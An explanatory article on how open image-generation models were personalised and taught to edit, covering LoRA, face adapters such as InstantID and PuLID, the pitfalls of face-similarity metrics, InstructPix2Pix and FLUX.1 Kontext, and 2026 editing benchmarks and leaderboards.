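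Let $W$ be one of the network's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The layer then uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The number $r$ is the rank, which limits how complicated the change can be. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 5) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 5) and (6, 10), where the second row is twice the first. A change of rank 16 is the sum of 16 such matrices. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change, and dividing by $r$ means users have less to readjust when they try another rank.

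The saving is easy to work out. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have

$$16 \times (1{,}024 + 1{,}024) = 32{,}768$$

weights, about 3 per cent as many. The compression only works if fine-tuning needs few independent patterns, which Hu and colleagues took as their hypothesis. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

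Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. It can still learn, as with ControlNet's zero convolutions, but if both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change.

LoRA also saves memory during training. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores running averages for every weight it adjusts but none for fixed weights. For GPT-3, LoRA cut memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The fixed weights still have to be in memory, which limits the saving. The file for each task shrank much more, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred specialised versions needed 354 gigabytes in all instead of 35 terabytes. Once the user merges the change into $W$, the model runs as fast as before, and subtracting the change restores the original.

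### From language models to Stable Diffusion

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA only on language models but noted that the principle applies to any layer that multiplies by a matrix. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers do this. The independent programmer Simo Ryu was the first to try LoRA on those layers, according to Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)*. *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, a GitHub page based on the project, explains that Ryu tried LoRA because full fine-tuning was slow and produced very large files, while Textual Inversion produced small files but worse pictures.

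Hugging Face then worked with Ryu to add LoRA to its Diffusers library. Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023) reports that a trained file was 3.29 megabytes, about a thousandth the size of the U-Net. Training could run on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, such as the consumer RTX 2080 Ti.

DreamBooth determines what the model trains on and LoRA determines which numbers training may change, so the two can be combined. Hugging Face's scripts let users do this, and five or ten pictures were usually enough. Replicate, a hosting company that also worked with Ryu, offered them as alternatives, though. According to its *Introducing LoRA*, DreamBooth took around twenty minutes on Replicate's service and produced several gigabytes of output, while LoRA could take as little as eight minutes and produced about 5 megabytes.

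Because the files were small, someone who already had the base model could download a new subject or style in seconds and switch between many of them without loading another full model. Hugging Face also gave users a scale setting that multiplies the LoRA's contribution, where 0 leaves the base model unchanged and 1 applies the full change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues later collected LoRA and several related methods for Stable Diffusion in an open-source library called LyCORIS.

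### People were harder than pets

Replicate summed up its early trials as "Better at styles, worse at faces." The faces were "stuck in uncanny valley", close to the person but visibly wrong. This was only Replicate's impression, and the company invited users to report better results.

*DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem using 150 reference pictures, including some of people. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how well each generated picture preserved the subject, based on shape, colour, texture and facial features. The table gives its ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. SDXL is a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

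| Method | Base model | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.358 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.640 | 0.488 | 0.199 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | SDXL | 0.751 | 0.543 | 0.311 |

DreamBooth did far worse on people than on animals, with or without LoRA. On the same base model, it scored below Textual Inversion on people but clearly above it on animals and objects. The good results on pets and backpacks in 2022 were therefore little evidence of how well it could reproduce a person's likeness. Peng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the importance of small facial details.

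However, the test by Peng and colleagues probably understates what a determined user could achieve. They used one picture of each subject, where DreamBooth normally uses three to five, and shortened the training to avoid overfitting. Both choices applied to every category, so they do not by themselves explain the gap between people and animals, but having only one photograph may hurt the results more for faces.

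### Personalising current open models

Newer base models made full retraining less attractive. A complete copy of FLUX.1 for each subject would take 24 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) instead personalises it with DreamBooth's captions and a rank-8 LoRA, typically from four to six pictures. The DreamBooth baseline in *Decoupled Guidance* (2026) retrains the whole U-Net on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but uses a rank-8 LoRA on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. LoRA carried over easily to these newer models because they are transformers, which consist largely of the matrix multiplications it was designed for, but LoRA files made for older models did not carry over.

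Researchers are still working out where in the network the change should go. Ordinary LoRA gives every chosen layer the same rank. *Diffu-LoRA* (Li and Zhu, 2026) starts with more rank-1 patterns than it will keep and gives each one a gate, a number that scales its effect. It trains the patterns on one part of the data and the gates on another, then removes the patterns with the lowest gates until the file is small enough. On Stable Diffusion, this gave better overall likeness and prompt-following than full fine-tuning or ordinary LoRA. The test subjects included human faces, with four to seven pictures of each from different angles.

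Forgetting has remained a problem too. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) applies DreamBooth with LoRA to models that both read and generate images, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro. The experiment trained each model on 19 subjects in a row, using six to ten pictures of each and a single LoRA for all of them. Unless the training also included samples unrelated to any subject, the models often lost the ability to learn anything new after two or three subjects. DreamBooth's second loss term addressed a similar weakness in 2022, also by mixing in other pictures.

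People also used LoRAs for more than subjects and styles. *Dream machine* (2026), a survey of creative tools, lists LoRAs that let Qwen-Image-Edit change a picture's lighting or camera angle, and others that let a small version of FLUX.2 remove objects. It also lists an online service that trains LoRAs for Qwen-Image and Z-Image, another open-weight model.

Improvement in personalisation is harder to measure. Many papers still use Ruiz and colleagues' 30 subjects, now known as DreamBench, but their scores do not agree. UNO, which needs no training for each subject, has a DINO score of 0.760 in *FocusDPO* (2025) and 0.492 in *PSR* (2025). That gap is more than twice the gap between DreamBooth and Textual Inversion. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) reports only 0.560 for DreamBooth with LoRA, after about three minutes of training per subject.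 Part of the disagreement may come from the network used for scoring. *CRAFT* (2026), for instance, uses the newer DINOv2. The base model also matters, and the hypernetworks paper notes that methods built on FLUX generally preserve more detail and follow prompts better.

Very high scores are also hard to interpret. *FocusDPO* reports 0.802 for its best method, more than the 0.774 that Ruiz and colleagues measured between real photographs of the same subject. A generated picture cannot be a better likeness than a real photograph, so the extra similarity may come from copying the reference picture's pose or framing. Peng and colleagues found a clear case of this in a version of IP-Adapter. It scored higher than DreamBooth with LoRA on DINO, 0.834 against 0.628, but human raters scored it lower for following the prompt, 0.541 against 0.821. Among its pictures, DINO scores had almost no correlation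 with the raters' judgments of likeness.

Training on the individual subject was still useful in 2026. On FLUX, general-purpose adapters such as OminiControl can depict a new subject from a reference picture without further training. But according to *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026), they often lose the details that distinguish one member of a class from another, and a faithful likeness still requires fine-tuning on the subject.

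## How did likeness come to need only one photograph?

Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA all need a new training run for every subject. Ye and colleagues trained IP-Adapter only once, before releasing it in August 2023. The user supplies a reference picture when generating an image, and the adapter passes information from the picture to the base model. Later adapters specialised in faces and let users depict a person from one photograph without training anything.

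### How IP-Adapter uses a reference picture

CLIP's image encoder turns the reference picture into a single vector. A small trained network then converts this vector into four tokens, each the same size as a prompt token.

The simplest way to use these tokens would be to append them to the prompt. Ye and colleagues tried this, and after the same 200,000 training steps the pictures were worse and less like the reference than those from their final design. They argue that the U-Net's key and value matrices learned to handle text and so lose information specific to images. They therefore gave each of the 16 cross-attention layers a second pair of matrices, $W'_K$ and $W'_V$, for the image tokens:

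$$Z_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K',V'), \qquad K' = C'W'_K,\quad V' = C'W'_V$$

$C'$ has one row for each of the four image tokens. Both terms use the same queries, so each position in the picture collects information from the text and the reference separately, and the layer adds the two results. The new matrices start as copies of the text matrices, and training changes only these new matrices and the small network.

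Users can change the image weight $\lambda$ for each picture. At 0, the second term disappears and the base model generates images as it did before. Larger values strengthen the influence of the reference image and weaken that of the prompt.

Ye and colleagues trained the adapter on about 10 million captioned pictures, using eight V100 processors. They compared it with models whose developers had trained the whole network to accept a picture as the prompt. Each model made four pictures from each of 5,000 photographs, and CLIP scored how closely the results matched the photograph and its caption.

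| Model | Trained parameters | Match to photograph | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD Image Variations (fine-tuned) | 860 million | 0.760 | 0.548 |
| SD unCLIP (fine-tuned) | 870 million | 0.810 | 0.584 |
| IP-Adapter | 22 million | 0.828 | 0.588 |
| Open unCLIP (trained from scratch) | 893 million | 0.858 | 0.608 |

IP-Adapter beat both fine-tuned models but not the model trained from scratch. A high CLIP score does not mean that the adapter reproduced a particular face or dog. Ye and colleagues acknowledged that the adapter matched a reference in content and style but reproduced the subject less faithfully than Textual Inversion or DreamBooth.

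### InstantID: a vector made for faces

*InstantID* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this weakness to CLIP, whose vectors mainly capture broad features such as composition, style and colour. InstantID replaces CLIP with a face-recognition network, which learns to give similar vectors to photographs of the same person and different vectors to photographs of different people. The resulting vector, called a face embedding, enters the base model through extra cross-attention layers like IP-Adapter's.

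InstantID's second network, IdentityNet, is a modified ControlNet. Its control map shows only five points: the eyes, the nose and two points on the mouth. Wang and colleagues chose so few because a detailed map would also fix the shape of the face and whether the mouth is open. With no points at all, the face varied too much. IdentityNet's cross-attention layers receive the face embedding instead of the prompt, so descriptions of the background cannot interfere with the face.

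InstantID needed only one photograph of a person, and users with several could average the embeddings. Wang and colleagues compared it with ready-made LoRAs, each trained on a particular person, from Civitai, a site where users share models. They judged InstantID's results competitive, but they gave only example pictures without scores, so the comparison shows that InstantID could match a LoRA but not how often it did.

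The face embedding also mixes traits such as age and gender, which makes them hard to edit separately. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024) add in *ConsistentID* that InstantID's fixed points make facial features look rigid.

### PuLID and the move to FLUX

Adapter makers usually crop the face from a training picture and train the model to reconstruct that same picture. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *PuLID* that this encourages the adapter to pass on everything it can, including details unrelated to identity. When a user later asks for a different style or pose, the adapter interferes with the prompt.

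PuLID adds a second kind of training to correct this. The model generates a picture from pure noise twice, with the same prompt and the same noise, once with the face and once without it. An accelerated version of SDXL makes this affordable, because it needs only four steps. An alignment loss penalises differences between the two runs inside the U-Net, and an identity loss penalises a poor likeness in the finished picture:

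$$L = L_{\text{diff}} + L_{\text{align}} + L_{\text{id}}, \qquad L_{\text{id}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(\phi(r),\,\phi(g)\bigr)$$

$L_{\text{diff}}$ is the ordinary diffusion loss, $\phi$ is a face-recognition network, $r$ is the reference face and $g$ is the generated one.

Guo and colleagues tested three adapters on the same accelerated base model with the same starting noise. IP-Adapter-FaceID is a later version of IP-Adapter that uses a face embedding. Face similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated and reference faces.

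| Method | Face similarity, 120 portraits | Face similarity, 50 portraits | Prompt match, 120 portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter-FaceID | 0.619 | 0.615 | 28.36 |
| InstantID | 0.725 | 0.614 | 28.72 |
| PuLID | 0.733 | 0.659 | 31.31 |

InstantID clearly beat IP-Adapter-FaceID on the first set of portraits but not on the second, so the ranking depends partly on whose photographs are tested. PuLID's advantage is clearer in following the prompt than in likeness.

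With ordinary training, it scored 0.561 for similarity and 29.06 for prompt match. Adding the identity loss raised similarity to 0.761 but cut prompt match to 24.91. The alignment loss then raised prompt match to 31.31 and lowered similarity only to 0.733.

Guo and colleagues later adapted PuLID to FLUX.1. *InfiniteYou* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a face adapter designed for FLUX.1 from the start. A smaller transformer receives the face embedding, and each of its blocks adds corrections to four consecutive blocks of the frozen base model. In the paper's test, average face similarity was 0.791 for InfiniteYou, 0.775 for the FLUX version of PuLID and 0.228 for a general-purpose IP-Adapter. All three worked with FLUX.1, so the IP-Adapter's low score suggests that a reference picture does little to preserve a face unless the adapter specialises in faces.

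Sixteen participants also compared InfiniteYou with PuLID on 70 sets of pictures, judging likeness, quality and prompt-following together, and preferred InfiniteYou 72.8 per cent of the time. An earlier training stage of InfiniteYou had produced a higher similarity, 0.828, but its pictures followed prompts less well.

### Why a high similarity score can mislead

Most of these tests rely on ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition method, or something similar. The identity loss in PuLID is 1 minus the score such a test reports, so training can raise the score through any change the recogniser responds to, even if a person wouldn't see a better likeness. *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged photographs of faces, calls this "metric leakage" and reports that training with an ArcFace loss improved the ArcFace score but harmed picture quality. Guo and colleagues similarly found that their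 identity loss sometimes blurred faces.

The problem remains even if the embedding is only an input. Face recognisers learn to ignore lighting, pose and texture, so an embedding may leave out freckles or a scar. An adapter that works from the embedding cannot restore those details, and a score based on the same embedding will hardly drop when they are missing.

It helps to score likeness with a different face recogniser from the one used in training, as Guo and colleagues did, but two recognisers trained for the same task may make the same errors. *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) added an ArcFace loss to a FLUX.1 add-on, and the add-on's similarity score for pictures of three or four people rose from 0.215 to 0.424. The benchmark also builds on ArcFace, so it is unclear how much of that gain people would notice.

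Scores could also be too high if the test subjects resemble people in the training data. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a paper on transferring facial identity, reports ArcFace scores with and without such subjects. Face-Adapter, one of the methods it compares, scored about the same with them (0.501) as without them (0.505).

Copying the reference photograph can inflate face-similarity scores as well as DINO scores. In *Meta-LoRA*, Topal, Budak and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that score an adapter's images against the same photograph it was given as a reference, because the adapter then scores higher by repeating that photograph's pose and gaze.

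Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, measured copying with a second photograph of the same person. Each adapter received the first photograph and a prompt describing the second. They defined copying as

$$M = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between two face embeddings, $g$ is the generated face, $r$ is the reference photograph and $t$ is the second photograph. $M$ is 1 if the generated face coincides with the reference and −1 if it coincides with the second photograph. InstantID's average similarities correspond to angles of about 62 degrees from the second photograph and 43 from the reference, while the two real photographs are 59 degrees apart. That gives $(62-43)/59$, or about 0.32, close to the 0.337 that Xu and colleagues report.

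| System | Similarity to reference | Similarity to second photograph | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| PuLID | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.315 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.630 | 0.439 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.425 | 0.178 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.408 | 0.324 | 0.099 |

The two real photographs had an average similarity of 0.521, so InstantID's 0.734 is higher than a second real photograph would normally score. InstantID leads WithAnyone by 0.156 when outputs are compared with the reference photograph, but by almost nothing when they are compared with the second photograph.

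Face adapters still scored well above FLUX.1 Kontext, a general editing model from Black Forest Labs, on both measures. Xu and colleagues designed both WithAnyone and the test. They trained WithAnyone with ArcFace losses, so their method addresses copying but not leakage.

*Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) offers another option, a retrieval test that uses the generated picture as a query and checks whether it matches the right individual in a gallery of near look-alikes. This is stricter than testing for general resemblance, and it also works for pets and belongings, which face recognisers cannot score.

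### Where likeness still fails

Group pictures remain difficult. In the test by Xu and colleagues, UniPortrait, another face adapter, scored 0.447 for similarity to the second photograph with one person, 0.367 with two, and 0.343 with three or four. GPT-4o seemed to improve in the largest groups, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to its prior knowledge of people from television series. Averaging scores over only the faces present can also hide the fact that a person is missing. *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) therefore pairs each reference with at most one generated face and scores any unmatched reference as 0.

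Yuan shows that overlapping faces in such pictures can mix or swap identities, and that very small faces lose details like the eyes. A prompt for three people with only two reference faces also gives unpredictable results.

Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, measured some of these effects on about 300 subjects. For GPT-Image-2, a closed model from OpenAI, similarity was about 0.71 when the face was large and 0.56 when it took up less than a tenth of the picture's height. Similarity also fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four edits, as small errors in one picture carried over to the next. Newer base models like this one can work from reference pictures without an add-on, but they have not removed the problem.

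Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells the identity-preserving product that came out best in their tests. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, but less of one for doubting that the other systems failed. They used raters who knew the person in the picture, because a stranger can compare two photographs but may miss what makes a face recognisable to friends. That part of the study had only ten subjects.

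Painted styles cause a different failure. *FlexID* (2026) describes faces from the SDXL version of PuLID as too smooth and clean, like a digital photograph pasted onto a painting. UNO, a general personalisation method, reproduced the style well but did not preserve the person's likeness.

### One training run for everybody

Fine-tuning for each person takes tens of minutes, according to Guo and colleagues. At 20 minutes each, fine-tuning for a thousand people would take about two weeks of computing. A face adapter takes a lot of computing to train, but its maker does this only once, and the user then needs almost no computing to add each new person. For InfiniteYou, the first training stage alone used 43 million real pictures and 128 H100 processors. The number of photographs needed also fell. Wang and colleagues say that a LoRA usually takes dozens, so someone with only one portrait online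 was a poor subject for it, but InstantID could work from that one portrait.

*Meta-LoRA* falls between the two approaches. Topal and colleagues trained the shared part on pictures of 1,450 people, using a single A6000 graphics card. They then fitted a small LoRA to one photograph of each new person in 375 training steps. The method still produces a separate file for each person.

Face adapters such as InstantID and PuLID don't need a separate model file for each person. The same download works for every face, and the photograph and its embedding can stay on the user's computer. A site can find, count and remove LoRAs that depict a named person, but it cannot do this with face adapters. Deleting an adapter would also block its legitimate uses, and copies already downloaded would still work.

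The number of likeness LoRAs on a site is therefore an incomplete measure of how many people users depict. If it falls, enforcement may have worked, or users may have switched to adapters. The count is still of some use because training on the individual can improve the result. Ren and colleagues found that separate LoRAs improved likeness on several open models, though less consistently across subjects and sometimes with lower picture quality.

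Some researchers instead try to stop models from reproducing a person's likeness at all. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) tests one such defence against DreamBooth, which produces a file for each person, and IP-Adapter, which does not.

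## How did models that drew from text learn to edit pictures?

Unlike a face adapter, which puts a face from a photograph into a new picture, an editing method has to change one thing in a photograph and keep the rest. Stable Diffusion learned to match pictures with captions, and that training didn't teach it to leave part of a picture unchanged. The first editing methods worked around this without any new training.

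### Two methods that needed no training

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method behind Stable Diffusion's image-variation script a year before the model came out. The script's strength setting is the paper's $t_0$, the point between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise) at which the program stops adding noise and starts removing it. Broad shapes survive the noise better than fine detail because they cover many positions, and random noise averaged over 100 positions shrinks to a tenth of its size. The model then generates new detail to fit the remaining shapes.

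Meng and colleagues designed SDEdit mainly for people who paint rough strokes of colour and want a realistic picture. As $t_0$ rose, the results became more realistic and less faithful to the strokes, and values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. They also proved a limit on how far the output can move from the input. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert x_{\text{in}} - x_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2\left(C\sigma^2 + d + 2\sqrt{-d\ln\delta} - 2\ln\delta\right)$$

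where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, $d$ is the number of values in the picture and $C$ is a cap on the squared size of the network's estimates. When $\sigma$ is small, the right-hand side is small too, which rules out a large change. Turning a horse into a dragon therefore takes a lot of noise. That noise also covers the rider, so the model draws a new rider along with the dragon. A user can protect the rider with a mask, but has to draw it by hand.

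Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, used the model's own record of the layout instead. The proportions in which each position draws on the words of the prompt largely determine where things go. The program draws two pictures from the same starting noise, one from the original prompt and one from the edited prompt. At each step it can copy the proportions from the first picture into the second. When the user swaps one word for another, the rule is

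$$\widehat M_t = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{if } t \ge \tau \\ M^*_t & \text{if } t < \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $M_t$ holds the original picture's proportions at step $t$, and $M^*_t$ holds the edited picture's. Since $t$ counts down, the program copies $M_t$ during the early steps, when the layout forms, and stops at $\tau$.

The right $\tau$ depends on the edit. Without copying, changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" produced a cake of a completely different shape. With copying at every step, changing a bicycle to a car in the prompt still produced a bicycle. The method also could not move an object to another place in the picture.

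Photographs were even harder to edit, because the program first had to find starting noise from which the model would reproduce the photograph, and the user had to write a prompt describing it. Hertz and colleagues found that the reproduction was often visibly distorted. Weaker guidance made the reproduction more accurate but also limited how much the user could change.

### How InstructPix2Pix learned from generated pairs

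In November 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model to follow editing instructions directly (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022, *InstructPix2Pix*). Each training example needed a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. Such examples were hard to collect in large numbers, so the researchers generated them.

InstructPix2Pix began with text alone. The researchers took 700 captions of internet pictures and, for each, wrote an instruction and a caption for the edited picture by hand. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples and used it to generate more. Given "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it could return the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". The final collection had 454,445 examples, about 650 for each one written by hand.

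Stable Diffusion 1.5 then drew a picture for each caption, using a version of Prompt-to-Prompt to keep the two alike. Brooks and colleagues could not tell from the text how much copying an edit needed. For each pair of captions they therefore drew 100 pairs of pictures, copying attention for a random share of the steps between 10 and 90 per cent, and let CLIP pick out the good ones. One of the scores they used was directional similarity:

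$$D = \cos\bigl(f(x_2)-f(x_1),\; g(c_2)-g(c_1)\bigr)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ give CLIP's vectors for a picture and a caption, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for before and after. $D$ is high when the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. The program kept a pair only if $D$ was at least 0.2, the two pictures had a similarity of at least 0.75, and each picture matched its caption. It kept at most four pairs per edit. Prompt-to-Prompt's main weakness mattered less here, because the program could try many amounts of copying and discard the failures.

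In the last step, Brooks and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the remaining pairs. They added input channels to the U-Net's first layer for the latent image of the original picture and initialized the new weights to zero, much as ControlNet later did with its zero convolutions. The text encoder received the edit instruction instead of a caption. Training took 25.5 hours on eight A100 processors, or 204 GPU hours, not counting the time spent generating the pairs. An edit took about nine seconds and needed no mask or description of the photograph.

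Users could set two guidance strengths, $s_I$ for the original picture and $s_T$ for the text:

$$\begin{aligned}\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing) &+ s_I\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(c_I,\varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing)\bigr] \\ &+ s_T\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(c_I,c_T) - \epsilon_\theta(c_I,\varnothing)\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

Here $c_I$ is the original picture, $c_T$ is the instruction and $\varnothing$ marks an input left empty. The formula omits the noisy latent image and the step number. The first bracket is the change in the prediction when the network is given the picture, and the second is the further change when it is also given the instruction. If both strengths are 1, the terms cancel and leave the network's ordinary prediction. Raising $s_I$ preserves more of the original, while raising $s_T$ strengthens the edit. Values of 1 to 1.5 for $s_I$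 and 5 to 10 for $s_T$ usually worked best, though Brooks and colleagues adjusted them for each picture.

InstructPix2Pix measured the trade-off by holding $s_T$ at 7.5 and varying $s_I$ from 1.0 to 2.2. It plotted the similarity between the original and edited pictures against directional similarity, and did the same for SDEdit on Stable Diffusion at strengths from 0.3 to 0.9. With both methods, stronger edits preserved less of the original, but InstructPix2Pix preserved noticeably more than SDEdit at the same directional similarity. Because both methods used Stable Diffusion, the gap between the curves is a fair indication of what the extra training added, though it may be somewhat too large because the training pairs were selected using the same kind of CLIP scores.

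In further runs, a model trained on a smaller set of generated data mostly made subtle changes or changes of style, and one trained on data that CLIP had not filtered preserved less of the original picture.

Stable Diffusion thus helped make the training data for its own extension and also supplied the starting weights. Open weights mattered for the drawing step because copying attention requires access to the network's internals. GPT-3 was closed, but the researchers needed only the text it produced.

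InstructPix2Pix also inherited weaknesses from Stable Diffusion and Prompt-to-Prompt, which were used to generate its training data. Like them, it had trouble counting and moving objects. It also could not change the viewpoint, and it sometimes altered far more than the user had asked for.

### Editing and reference images move into base models

By 2025, developers were training image editors themselves. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that Black Forest Labs built from its text-to-image model FLUX.1. The company used millions of examples, each containing two related pictures and an instruction. The team included Rombach and Esser, who had led the development of Stable Diffusion. The team credits InstructPix2Pix with showing the promise of generated pairs, but says they limit how varied and realistic the edits can be.

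Kontext turns the original picture into tokens and appends them to the tokens of the picture it is drawing. Every token has a label $(i, h, w)$, where $h$ and $w$ give its row and column, and $i$ is 0 for the new picture and 1 for the original. Attention can therefore match positions across the two pictures and still tell them apart. A second reference picture would get $i = 2$, although Kontext was trained with only one reference. Batifol and colleagues also tried stacking the two pictures as extra channels, as InstructPix2Pix does, but this did worse in early experiments.

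Kontext uses the same mechanism to edit a picture and to preserve a likeness. A user can ask it to remove an object from a photograph or to show the same character in another setting, with no separate LoRA. Black Forest Labs tested it on 1,026 tasks based on user requests. Human raters ranked the hosted versions first for local edits, text edits and keeping a character consistent, but OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 did better on edits to the whole picture. Black Forest Labs also released a 12-billion-parameter version, Kontext [dev], with open weights.

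Alibaba followed in August 2025 with Qwen-Image-Edit, which the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes as a further-trained version of Alibaba's text-to-image model. A model that processes both text and pictures extracts the original picture's meaning, and an autoencoder preserves its visual detail. The September version could combine two people, or a person and a product, after Qwen trained it on pictures joined side by side.

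Users had to download Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit separately from the models that drew from text. In November 2025, FLUX.2 combined drawing and editing in one model. It accepts up to ten reference images and edits pictures of up to 4 megapixels. Black Forest Labs advertised that it could depict a given character, object or style with "No need for finetuning". People still fine-tuned it, and its Hugging Face page lists 16 adapters and 19 fine-tuned versions.

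Most of the leading open models of late 2026 have the same functions. Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September, has 7 billion parameters, takes ten reference images and runs on consumer graphics cards, according to the news site gen-ai.news (2026). In October, Black Forest Labs announced a model with only 5.6 billion parameters in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). It also takes ten references, and it lets users draw boxes to place objects or confine an edit. The Chinese company MiniMax followed in November with H3-Image, which combines generation, references and editing in one model, according to gen-ai.news' *MiniMax H3-Image* (2026). The newest FLUX editor is not openly available, but customers can use it through Black Forest Labs' service or license the weights, according to the company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

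### How good the open editors are

One common test, GEdit-Bench, uses real users' instructions in 11 categories and scores the results from 0 to 10. *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing* (2026) gives scores for several generations of editors, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, people instead see two edits of the same picture, without the models' names, and vote for the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess.

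| Model | Released | GEdit-Bench | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | November 2022 | 3.68 | n/a |
| GPT-Image-1 (closed) | April 2025 | 7.53 | 982 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | June 2025 | 6.00 | 856 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | August 2025 | 7.56 | 918 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | n/a | 1000 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | n/a | 1074 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst (closed) | September 2026 | n/a | 1181 |

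On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by $\Delta$ points should win a share $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of their comparisons. GPT-Image-2.5 leads Qwen-Image-2.1 by 107 points, so voters should prefer it about 65 per cent of the time, and Qwen-Image-2.1 should beat Kontext [dev] about 78 per cent of the time. Open editors have therefore improved quickly but remain behind the best closed one.

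On Arena (2026), a site that also ranks models by votes, Qwen-Image-2.1 was the highest-ranked open editor on 16 November. Its score was 90 per cent of the leader's 1,519 points, a gap of around 150, so the leader should win about 70 per cent of comparisons between the two. The percentage of the leader's score means little by itself, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

The rankings differ more for older models. GPT-4.1 scored Qwen-Image-Edit and GPT-Image-1 about equally, but the Artificial Analysis ratings imply that people preferred GPT-Image-1 in 59 per cent of comparisons. Arena ranks GPT-Image-1 two places below Kontext [dev], while Artificial Analysis rates it 126 points higher. GEdit-Bench also leaves out changes of viewpoint and pictures made from a reference, as the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) points out.

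He, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested these harder requests in *From Evaluation to Evolution*. Their 2,740 tasks often combine several changes with a list of things to preserve, and an AI judge checks every item before giving a score out of 5. The best closed model led the best open one by 0.21 points on edits to a single picture, by 0.41 on edits involving text and by 0.81 on tasks with several references. Working from reference images is a standard feature of open models, but still one of their weaker ones. The test did not include Qwen-Image-2.1 or FLUX 3 Image Klein. Even the closed GPT-Image-2 made serious mistakes. Of its 644 single-picture edits that scored 4 or more, 49 per cent badly failed at least one item.

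He and colleagues also trained LoRAs to repair weaknesses, using 25,000 generated examples for each. FLUX.2 [dev]'s average score in the five categories chosen for it rose from 1.083 to 3.517. That is a very large gain for a small add-on, but the starting score looks too low, and part of the gain may come from fixing a mismatch between FLUX.2 and this kind of test. On single-picture edits, He and colleagues scored FLUX.2 [dev] at 1.828 and the November 2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit at 3.588, yet FLUX.2 [dev] is only 22 points behind in Artificial Analysis' votes. The LoRA for Qwen-Image-Edit raised its score by 13 per cent in the five categories chosen for that model. Another LoRA, trained for weak categories on GEdit-Bench, slightly lowered the model's overall score on that benchmark.

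### Did add-ons forecast the next base models?

Control, likeness and editing all began as add-ons for Stable Diffusion and later became functions of open base models.

| Function | Early add-on | Base model with the function built in | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and layout | ControlNet, February 2023 | Qwen-Image-Edit, September 2025 | 31 months |
| Likeness from a reference | IP-Adapter, August 2023 | FLUX.1 Kontext, June 2025 | 22 months |
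| Written edits | InstructPix2Pix, November 2022 | FLUX.1 Kontext, June 2025 | 31 months |

The developers knew this earlier work. Qwen advertised its control feature as support for ControlNet, and Batifol and colleagues name IP-Adapter and InstructPix2Pix among their predecessors. For these functions, the popular add-ons of 2023 gave a good idea of what an open image model could do in 2025.

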